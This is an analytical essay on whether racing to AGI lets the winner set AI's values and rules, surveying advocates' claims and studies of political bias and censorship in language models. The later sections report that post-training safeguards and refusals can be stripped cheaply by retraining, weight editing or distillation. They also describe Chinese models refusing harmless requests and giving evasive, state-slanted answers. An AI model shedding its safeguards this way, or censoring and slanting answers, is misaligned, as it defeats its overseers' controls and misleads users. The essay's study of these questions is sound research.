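# Setting the values and rules of advanced AI as a reason to race for AGI

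## The argument that the first to build AGI will set its values and rules

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Nobody knows when either will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here.

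Many politicians and technology executives in the United States want their country to build AGI before China does. Part of their argument is military and part is political. The political argument is that the first country to build AGI would put its own values into the systems, write the world's rules for AI, and perhaps make its form of government permanent. This argument appears in company essays, newspaper articles and government plans, often in a sentence or two, and its advocates rarely explain how being first would lead to these results.

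### Racing, and what nuclear weapons put out of reach

A country is racing to AGI when its decisions about advanced AI aim mainly at getting there before a rival and it accepts extra risk to move faster. A country can therefore do a great deal of AI research without racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) infer from this definition that a racing country prioritizes avoiding anything that might slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors.

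The usual goal of a race is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. AGI could give a country this advantage by doing most work, including research. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic growth and the development of technology, and a country far ahead in both would soon be far ahead in weapons.

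Mutual nuclear vulnerability keeps better weapons from leading to world domination. Under this condition, each nuclear rival can still destroy the other after suffering a first attack. Suppose the United States builds AGI first and equips its forces so well that China would lose any battle. If Washington then tried to impose a new government on China by force, China could still destroy American cities despite losing on the battlefield. No conquest is worth such a loss, and both governments know this, so a threat of conquest would not be very credible. The same would be true if China built AGI first.

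Some advocates of racing deny that this vulnerability would last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. He expects that better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each warhead that got through. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, allows that the deterrent may hold but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

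If Aschenbrenner is right, racing needs no separate argument about values and rules, because a conqueror can impose whatever it likes. The political case for racing needs its own support only if deterrents survive, so we assume here that they do and that no country can win by force. Amodei raises the possibility that, even then, a country could come under foreign control through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

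### What the advocates promise

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument in the Washington Post in July 2024. He asked who would control the future of AI and gave two possible answers. Either the United States and its allies would spread the technology and its benefits, or "nations or movements that don't share our values" would use AI to entrench and extend their power. He saw "no third option". In a passage that OODA Loop (2024) reprinted, he warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would spy on their own citizens in new ways, build cyberweapons and force American companies to share user data. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists his four remedies as stronger security, more infrastructure, a trade diplomacy for AI and new models for global norms. Because Altman's article discusses values, norms and cyberweapons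 together, a reader could easily mistake them for the same problem.

Amodei described a fuller plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He called it an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping the key chips from their rivals. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a choice between converting to liberal democracy and sharing in the economic benefits of AI, or facing a superior military. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* read the essay as a vision of AI perhaps securing the "long-term hegemony" of Western democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark opposes the whole strategy, and in *The AGI Entente Delusion* he reports that others privately call it "hegemony"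 or "crush China". The military threat loses most of its force against a nuclear-armed state, so persuading such a state would depend almost entirely on the economic benefits.

Amodei's two essays of 2026 dwell more on the fear of losing. In the earlier one, he argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse but AI would not. If an autocracy also had a lead over other countries, he thinks the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He argues that a coalition of democracies with the upper hand in AI could prevent this, contain the autocracies and limit their abuses. In the later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that democracies should build AI "according to their common values", share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and make life outside the coalition steadily less attractive. Each member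 would keep full authority over its own affairs. In the same few pages, he calls AI the likely dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

The most explicit statement about rules is in Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), which says that the political systems in which developers create the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms" for the technology. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip export controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models by harvesting their outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set norms. In the second, Washington has done neither. Chinese models trail by a few months, cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer markets, and authoritarian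 governments shape the rules. The American lead in the first version has benefits beyond setting norms, since it also deters aggression, attracts allies and talent, and gives Washington leverage in trade talks.

Aschenbrenner argues that robotic police loyal to one leader would end the risk of coups and popular revolts, so a dictator with superintelligence could hold power indefinitely. He says the United States should use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he says American military power ultimately upheld. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he described the stakes as "what the world order for the next century will be".

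American officials promise much from winning the AI race but give few details about what the winner would gain. The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer. In 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In September 2026, Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

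The officials also disagree on what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Transformer reports that for David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, America wins when the world runs on American technology. That kind of win comes from sales and does not require AGI. Amodei rejects this view when it is applied to chips for China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Both camps expect their policies to lead to American influence, but their policies on chip exports are nearly opposite.

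Some of these advocates also have a commercial interest in the argument. In its submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright limits on training data, among other things. Such an interest doesn't make the argument false, but it is a good reason to ask how being first to build AGI would let someone set its values and rules.

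### Three prizes under one name

The table sets side by side what four of these texts have to say about values, about rules and about power.

| Text | Values | Rules | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024 | Rivals who "don't share our values" | New models for global norms | Spying and cyberweapons |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Freedom and democracy against the Party's version of truth | Safety norms that the United States enforces abroad | Decisive military advantage; dictators who cannot fall |
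| Amodei, 2026 | AI that follows the coalition's "common values" | Compatible safety standards among members | Mutual defence; AI as the main source of military strength |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Leading systems with a democratic stamp | Democracies set rules and norms | Deterrence and an edge in cyber operations |

All four fill every column, but none treats the columns as separate claims that need separate support. Even the word "values" has more than one meaning. Altman's phrase refers to the values of nations. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, quoted in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), meant the values of the machine. She said China would "program the AI with Chinese values", so America had to make sure that its own became "the values of the world". A government can hold admirable values while its companies sell a model that reflects none of them.

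It helps to take the prize apart.

A model's values are the moral and political leanings that its developer gives it through training and that show in its answers and actions. They reach the people who use that particular model.

Rules for using AI are laws, treaties, technical standards and conditions of sale. They apply to people and companies using any model. Other governments have to agree to them, or at least stop opposing them.

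A lasting political order is a form of government that revolt, defeat or slow change is no longer likely to end. Aschenbrenner and Amodei write that AI would create such an order by replacing the soldiers and police whose possible disobedience restrained earlier dictators.

A country could win any of these without the others, and two such splits have rough historical precedents. American engineers gave the internet a decentralised design and open protocols, Drexel recalls, but China went on to build the Great Firewall on top of it and export censorship tools. The United States had the technology first, but that did not ensure the technology would keep reflecting American values. With nuclear weapons, the American monopoly lasted only four years. The rules came later and took decades to develop, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency and agreements with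 a Soviet Union that had a large arsenal of its own.

Amodei himself describes a case in which a lasting political order could form without anyone winning the race. Several powers each have strong AI, none can overpower the others, and each permanently represses its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Mutual nuclear vulnerability makes that world easier to imagine. An American lead in AI would not by itself help people living under another nuclear power's AI police.

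The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a related objection, that a country's authoritarian rule at home does not show that it threatens anyone else. This is a fair criticism of advocates who jump from repression in Xinjiang to domination of the world. It applies less well to Anthropic's narrower claim that Beijing already exports surveillance technology and that other autocrats use it to stifle dissent, because that harm crosses borders without any conquest.

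### Three ways for values to spread

Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, criticizes the AI race even though he is not soft on China. He thinks American leaders hold three different views of how competition with China will decide the moral character of AI, mostly without noticing which one they are using.

In the most common picture, which he calls "breakaway dominance", one country masters AI first, gains a general advantage in power, and its values spread as a by-product. The model is Britain, whose language, law and institutions spread around the world because steam engines and mechanised looms had made it powerful. If this is right, a government need not think about values at all and only has to develop AI faster than its rival.

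Drexel has two objections. First, the leader would need a breakthrough it could defend to break away and dominate, and he says even bullish researchers increasingly doubt there will be a takeoff in which AI improves itself faster than humans could improve it. Second, the competition is too close, with Chinese labs usually months behind at a fraction of the cost.

The scepticism about takeoff looks like the weaker of the two objections. Amodei says that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and that the feedback loop has begun, and Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think the early stages are arguably visible. These claims don't show that an explosive takeoff is coming, but they make one harder to dismiss. The objection that the race is close is better supported, since even Anthropic, which has strong reasons to stress an American advantage, put that advantage at only "at least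 several months". The company blames smuggled chips and copied models for the narrow gap and thinks that better enforcement could widen it. Whether that is true matters a great deal to the idea that the leader could break away.

The second picture is of encoded values, the ethics that designers build into a technology on purpose or by accident. Drexel's oldest example is the Roman aqueduct, which supplied public fountains first, then public baths, and private homes last. Designers can build values into AI far more directly than into stonework, and China's government has recognized this and requires models to uphold "core socialist values". Drexel finds American efforts thin. He describes many company principles as window dressing and notes that American firms helped build China's surveillance apparatus. On this view, a government needs a clear idea of what democratic AI is for and the will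 to spread it. Drexel thinks a pure capability race would more likely lead to cheap authoritarian AI spreading around the world and outselling slightly better American products.

The third picture is of control regimes, the shared rules and institutions that rival powers build up over time. Drexel has little faith in meetings of well-meaning scientists or in United Nations resolutions. He points instead to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which laid the groundwork for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The speech was also a propaganda success and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad. Later treaties that capped the number of weapons let the United States pursue better ones at lower cost. Rules can therefore serve the country that drafts them. Drexel thinks the United States is better placed than China to draft them because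 it has more allies and a longer record in technology diplomacy, though he concedes that China is also trying.

Being first is the main factor only in breakaway dominance. Encoded values depend on whose models people use and on what the developer put in them. Control regimes depend on who can get other governments to negotiate. A technical lead helps with both, and Drexel notes that success in one can help with the other, since a country whose systems are widely used has more influence when the rules are negotiated. But a runner-up with low prices or good diplomats could do well in either. So advocates often defend a race to AGI by pointing to benefits that racing might not be the best way to get.

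### The argument in premises

Put as fairly as possible, the political case for racing goes like this:

1. The country that builds AGI first gains much more influence than its rivals over the values in AI systems, the rules for their use, or the political order of the world.
2. That influence lasts well beyond the moment when rivals build AGI too.
3. The leader's values and rules are better for the world than those that its rivals would bring.
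4. Racing makes it substantially more likely that the country will be first.
5. The expected gain from all this is greater than the risk that racing adds.

Therefore the country should race.

The argument needs all five premises. The prize depends on the first three all being true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives the first premise a 70 per cent chance, and each of the next two a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of the whole prize at about 34 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and 70 per cent is generous for claims with so little evidence.

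The first premise needs a separate answer for each part of the prize, for the reasons already given. The second has one serious argument in its favour: AI may soon design its own successors. Amodei worries that if each generation builds the next, the leader could gain a runaway advantage. Without something like that, the lead would be the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, which is a short time to settle politics for a century.

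The advocates are more hesitant about the third premise than their slogans suggest. Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can find and correct its mistakes. This reason is attractive, but it is hard to reconcile with installing a set of values permanently. He also expects that whoever holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush dissent. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of those who might misuse it to seize power, just below the Chinese Communist Party, and he also lists AI companies.

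Whether racing makes a country more likely to be first depends on what its rival does. If China is not trying to reach AGI first, an American sprint does little to improve America's chances, and it may persuade Beijing to start racing. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and concentrates on putting AI to use across industry. Several Chinese companies do say that they are pursuing AGI, so the absence of a government race makes China less likely to be first but does not rule it out. Racing also helps less if the results leak. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, warned in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished system.

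The fifth premise is that the prize outweighs the dangers of haste, above all the danger of building systems that nobody can control. Advocates respond that a comfortable lead improves safety because the leader has time to stop and check. That reasoning does not apply to a close race, where nobody has a comfortable lead.

### A race without a finish line

In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what happens if powerful AI does not bring a decisive strategic advantage. They observe that a race has a defined goal, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. World domination would be such a goal, but without it they find it unclear what else could count as the finish. Losing also becomes much less frightening, because the winner cannot dominate the other nations, at least not if they act together, and the others may catch up in time.

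In their model of the race, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. On the view that favours racing, a country that races alone gets 4, two that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. So both race and get 2 each, which is worse than the 3 each they would get if both held back.

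The payoff of 0 assumes that a country that holds back while its rival races will end up under the rival's domination. If it would instead keep its nuclear weapons, its own government and a fair chance of catching up, and that outcome is worth more than the 2 it gets when both race, the best reply to a racing rival is to hold back. The winner's payoff of 4 should also come down, because the winner no longer gets the world. If it also falls below 3, the payoff when both hold back, then holding back is better whatever the rival does. None of this proves that the payoffs change this much. It shows that the claim "we must race because they will" depends mostly on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which neither side can do while each is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons.

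Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI racing to exclude contests without a decisive strategic advantage, but governments may compete just as hard in such contests. Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" over values, rules and norms. It still wants the largest lead it can get. An ongoing contest may be worse for safety than a race with an end, because the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can relax.

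A country that comes second keeps its deterrent and can build its own AGI a year or two later. Its one remaining fear would be that it may not be able to undo whatever the leader has made permanent by then. The argument therefore depends far more on the premise that early influence lasts than its advocates usually admit.

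## How political values enter AI models, and how easily they are changed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide the evidence on whether the first country to build AGI could choose the values of the world's AI systems. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict text. Political opinions enter the weights through the text the model learns from and through later training that shapes its answers, rather than through programmers typing them in. The company that runs the model can also add filters on top.

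### Training text

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, most of it from the internet. The model learns grammar and facts this way, as well as how people usually talk about a subject. If most Chinese text about Xi Jinping praises him, the model will tend to praise him too when asked about him in Chinese.

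In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese state media reaches chatbots through their training data. They gathered about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or spread through a study app, and searched for their wording in the Chinese part of an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with the articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of the material.

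To test whether such text changes a model, the team further trained Llama 2, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of its answers were friendlier to the Chinese government than the original model's. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles it said no and called China a democracy. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the model friendlier to the government, but less so.

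American companies' products show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions in Chinese and in English. They judged the Chinese answer friendlier to Beijing 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Waight and colleagues then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

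The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they train their models. Chinese text may also be friendlier to China for reasons unrelated to the state. But the retraining experiment shows that the mechanism works, at least in a small model. A separate study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it covered.

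The Chinese government has probably already shifted the answers of American models a little, without building any AI, by publishing a great deal of freely available text and deleting what it dislikes. A country can therefore lead in AI without fully controlling the politics of its own systems, which complicates the case for racing.

### Ratings and written specifications

After pre-training, a model will continue any text in the same style, including abuse and propaganda. Its developer therefore shapes its behavior through further training, called post-training. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and more training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The raters can be paid workers or, in a method Anthropic calls constitutional AI, another AI model that judges by written principles.

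Political values enter a model through the raters' instructions and through the raters themselves. Suppose two answers about a strike are equally accurate, but one opens with the workers' complaints and the other with the disruption to commuters. If raters consistently prefer one opening, the model will learn to favor it, even though nobody decided that the model should take a side on strikes.

Some companies publish the principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic first published a constitution for its model Claude in 2023 and rewrote it in January 2026, and OpenAI has had a Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair, and by default Claude should keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, as a professional would with a client. Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. OpenAI wants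 its models to present contested subjects objectively and not to push users towards an agenda.

The companies ask for restraint on most political questions, and neither document reads like a plan to spread American democracy. Restraint is not neutral everywhere, since a balanced account of Taiwan's status is acceptable in California but could be an offence in Beijing. But if these documents are a guide to what an American winner would install, the world would mostly get AI that sets out several views and avoids choosing between them, which is a more modest prize than the "values of the world" that Sinema had in mind.

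A specification also describes only how the company wants its model to behave. Training may not fully produce that behavior, so the only way to find out what the model does is to test it.

### Filters

The last layer is outside the model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek's own app, server-side filters check both questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite a reply when it touches a forbidden subject. Baidu's Ernie Bot has gone further, suggesting a change of subject and then erasing the earlier conversation, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

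A company can change this layer in an afternoon, without retraining the model. Waight and colleagues recall that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, admitted that a change to the software around its chatbot Grok had steered it towards one political topic. This speed helps a company fix mistakes, but it also means that the people in charge can change the values in this layer whenever they want.

### What Beijing and Washington require

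Both governments have told developers how they want language models to handle politics. The Chinese rules cover far more companies and restrict much more of what a model may say.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government, July 2025 |
| Applies to | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
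| Content | Must uphold "core socialist values"; must not incite subversion or separatism or harm the nation's image | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" |
| Checks | Security assessment and registration before launch, audits afterwards | Terms in the purchase contract |
| Penalty | Fines or closure | Loss of the contract, with the cost of removing the model |

A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical requirements for complying with the Chinese measures. Each company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern China's political system and history, so a company cannot comply just by making its model refuse all political questions. The model must also give acceptable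 answers to the permitted ones. A national version of the standard took effect in November 2025, and by that month 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The regulator follows up after launch. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies had to tighten their filters, and one, BaiChuan, also had to drop questionable sources of training data. So the state's demands affect both the training data and the final filters.

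The American order does not cover models for private customers, though companies may find it cheaper to sell everyone the model that satisfies the government. A company can satisfy part of the order by disclosing documents such as its specification or its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The order takes a political side by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) had warned the year before that nobody can define ideological neutrality well enough to enforce it, and that attempts to enforce it invite political abuse. A new president could cancel the order on his first day, and a later order could require something close to the opposite.

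It is harder to show that the Chinese rules cause the behaviour of Chinese models. Pan and Xu tested one model from before the measures took effect, ChatGLM, and it refused far fewer political questions than the three later Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation causing the difference, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and one early model is a weak basis for comparison.

### Refusals

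Audits of political leaning measure several things that are easily confused: whether a model declines to answer, whether it answers with a slant, and whether it has a different general outlook, which would show even on subjects that no censor cares about.

Pan and Xu measured refusals most directly, by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Asking in English lowered refusals somewhat, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or lower capability do not fully explain it.

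These percentages depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals across a broader range of social issues between July and September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

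To isolate the political part of models' refusals, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused much more often when the place was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the people wanted to march peacefully in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among China's internet censors, who tolerate a good deal of criticism but crack down on anything that could bring a crowd together. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused to help with some harmless criticism.

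The average gap between Chinese and American models in this study depended on which models were included. The comparison within each model is stronger evidence because it holds everything else about the model fixed, but it does not show whether the law, the training text or the company's own caution produced the pattern.

These refusals are local, which is the most important point for anyone worried about values spreading around the world. A government that fears protest in Chengdu gets a model that won't help organize one there but is much more willing to help with a protest in Nairobi. That is bad for people in China and for Chinese speakers abroad, but it looks more like an effort to control information at home than to export an ideology.

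### Slanted answers

Some models seem to censor more often with slanted answers than with refusals, which can make it harder for users to notice that something is missing. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's model R1 censored and three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. It gave the other 97.3% a stock answer favourable to China, without the step-by-step reasoning it normally writes first. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it recited the official position that Taiwan has always belonged to China.

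Pan and Xu found that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such errors are not always due to censorship, since a model that knows little about an obscure dissident may make something up. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' answers.

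In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American ones. The news site iHLS reported that the test used 190 questions, in English and Chinese. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the models repeated these narratives, and the number could be small even for DeepSeek. CAISI also had a political client, and the commerce secretary introduced the results with the words "American AI dominates". But the finding agrees with the academic studies, and there is no particular reason to doubt that DeepSeek's models repeat more of these narratives.

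A later CAISI test is more informative about other countries. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that this open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI went along with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese and higher in English, so the pattern varies by company. If the Kimi result is typical, though, a user in Mexico or Egypt would meet much less of Beijing's politics in a Chinese model than a user in Shanghai would. Advocates of racing worry most about countries like Mexico and Egypt, where cheap Chinese models might spread.

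### General outlook

To look for broader differences in outlook, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without hinting that they wanted opinions. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure, from very negative to very positive. Because the figures carried labels such as "equality" or "free market", the team could work out which causes each model tended to favour.

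The models' ratings of people varied by region. Western models gave relatively favorable ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models did so for those associated with nationalization and traditional morality. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English, the largest gaps again mostly involved China and countries friendly to it. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, and the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

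Models from the same country also differed widely. Among the American models, Google's Gemini and Grok were at opposite ends of the range. Gemini favoured progressive figures, while Grok preferred those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more supportive of China and central planning, while Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe, perhaps because Alibaba wanted international customers. So "American values" in AI could mean quite different things depending on which American company built AGI first.

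The study's weaknesses are that the models graded their own descriptions and that the team did not try to identify what caused the differences. But its test was more realistic than the usual political questionnaires, because people really do ask chatbots who somebody was.

Models from both countries also refuse many of the same requests. Naseh and colleagues examined an earlier set of 1,156 questions used to test for Chinese censorship, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the questions asked for something dangerous and only happened to mention China. Developers in both countries train their models to refuse help with making explosives, hacking into computers or producing sexual images of children. If researchers leave such requests in a test, they will count ordinary safety refusals as political censorship.

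The audits support Altman and Anthropic on one point, that it matters whose model people use to learn about China. They give much less support to the idea that Chinese models apply a whole authoritarian philosophy to questions about schools in Brazil or taxes in Kenya. However, few of the audits tested for this, and they could have missed a subtle difference.

### Taking the censorship out of DeepSeek

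DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download, run and alter its weights. Part of R1's censorship was in the weights, so it continued when people ran the model on their own computers, where DeepSeek's filters did not apply.

Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American search company Perplexity had retrained the model and named the result R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. According to the directory site There's AI For That, Perplexity chose about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors and post-trained the model on about 40,000 user questions. Perplexity writes in *R1 1776* that human annotators and AI judges checked the model's responses to more than 1,000 examples in several languages for evasive or sanitized answers, and that it now answers freely and reasons about as well as before.

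Perplexity had tested its own model, but Naseh and colleagues later tried R1 1776 on their 10,030 questions and found none of R1's censorship patterns. The result is impressive, although those patterns were quite specific. R1 would omit its chain of reasoning, then refuse or give a stock answer. The test would have missed a milder slant in a well-reasoned answer. It seems fair to conclude that Perplexity removed the crude censorship, and that nobody has shown whether anything subtler is left.

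Other groups got similar results with different methods, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Some retrained R1 on factual answers to forbidden questions, and others changed or removed the weights most closely tied to censorship. In each case, the model kept most of its ability.

A test from July 2026 suggests that censorship can also disappear by accident. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the smaller model answered that the evidence showed such camps. CTGT compared the two on 152 pairs of questions and found that the censorship had not carried over. The test covered only one pair of models,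 the smaller one was built for financial work, and CTGT does not know why the censorship disappeared.

If distillation often works like this, a Chinese lab that trains its model on the outputs of an American one may also get much of the American model's skill but few of the values in its constitution.

### Why the last layer of training comes off first

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why post-training is so easy to undo. A model learns from far more text in pre-training than in post-training. Further training, even on a small amount of new material, tends to move it back towards what it learned in pre-training.

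Ji and colleagues treat a model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. They derive that when a model is trained on a little new data, its fit to the post-training data worsens faster than its fit to the pre-training data, roughly in proportion to how much more pre-training data there was. If there was 10,000 times as much, the fit to the post-training data worsens about 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring a lot and the stiff one hardly at all.

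Researchers tested how easily post-training can be reversed in two experiments. In the first, they saved three successive versions of a model during post-training, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Moving a model back towards an earlier version was easier than moving it forward in every combination of three models and three datasets. In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with the most training in good behaviour lost that behaviour fastest at first, and then the decline slowed as they approached their pre-trained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

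These experiments covered safety, truthfulness, general instructions and the tone of film reviews, but not politics, and the models were small even at the time. The derivation also depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, which should make k smaller and the effect weaker.

If the result applies to political values, it explains why Perplexity needed only tens of thousands of questions to change a model that had cost so much to train. It would also apply to American models. A model's even-handedness, or its refusal to help with a coup, comes largely from post-training, so a modest amount of further training could remove it. The model's politics would then be closer to those of its pretraining text, which is not neutral. The Chinese text, for example, contains a good deal of state media.

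### Open and hosted models

A company that keeps its model's weights private has much more control over the model's values. Customers can send questions and receive answers, but they have no access to the weights. The company can correct a slant for every user at once and cut off anyone who tries to get around its rules. A foreign ministry that dislikes the model's account of its country's history can complain or stop using the model, but it cannot retrain the model without the company's permission.

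A company loses most of this control once it publishes the weights. It can still filter its own app, but other people can run the model without the filters, retrain it or use it to train another one, and the company can't recall the copies. Liu and colleagues distinguish limits in a company's service, which apply only there, from limits in the weights, which are carried over to every copy. R1's stock answers about Taiwan therefore reached people who had never used DeepSeek's app, until someone removed those answers from the weights.

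Most users of an open-weight model won't retrain it to change its values. A small firm that builds a customer service tool on a Chinese model, for example, has no reason to test the model's opinions about Tiananmen Square and could pass them on without knowing. Because an open-weight model is free and easy to copy, it can spread its maker's values widely, but those values are also easier to change than a hosted model's. The maker loses influence over users who care about the model's values, including any government that wants its own values in the system and can afford to retrain it.

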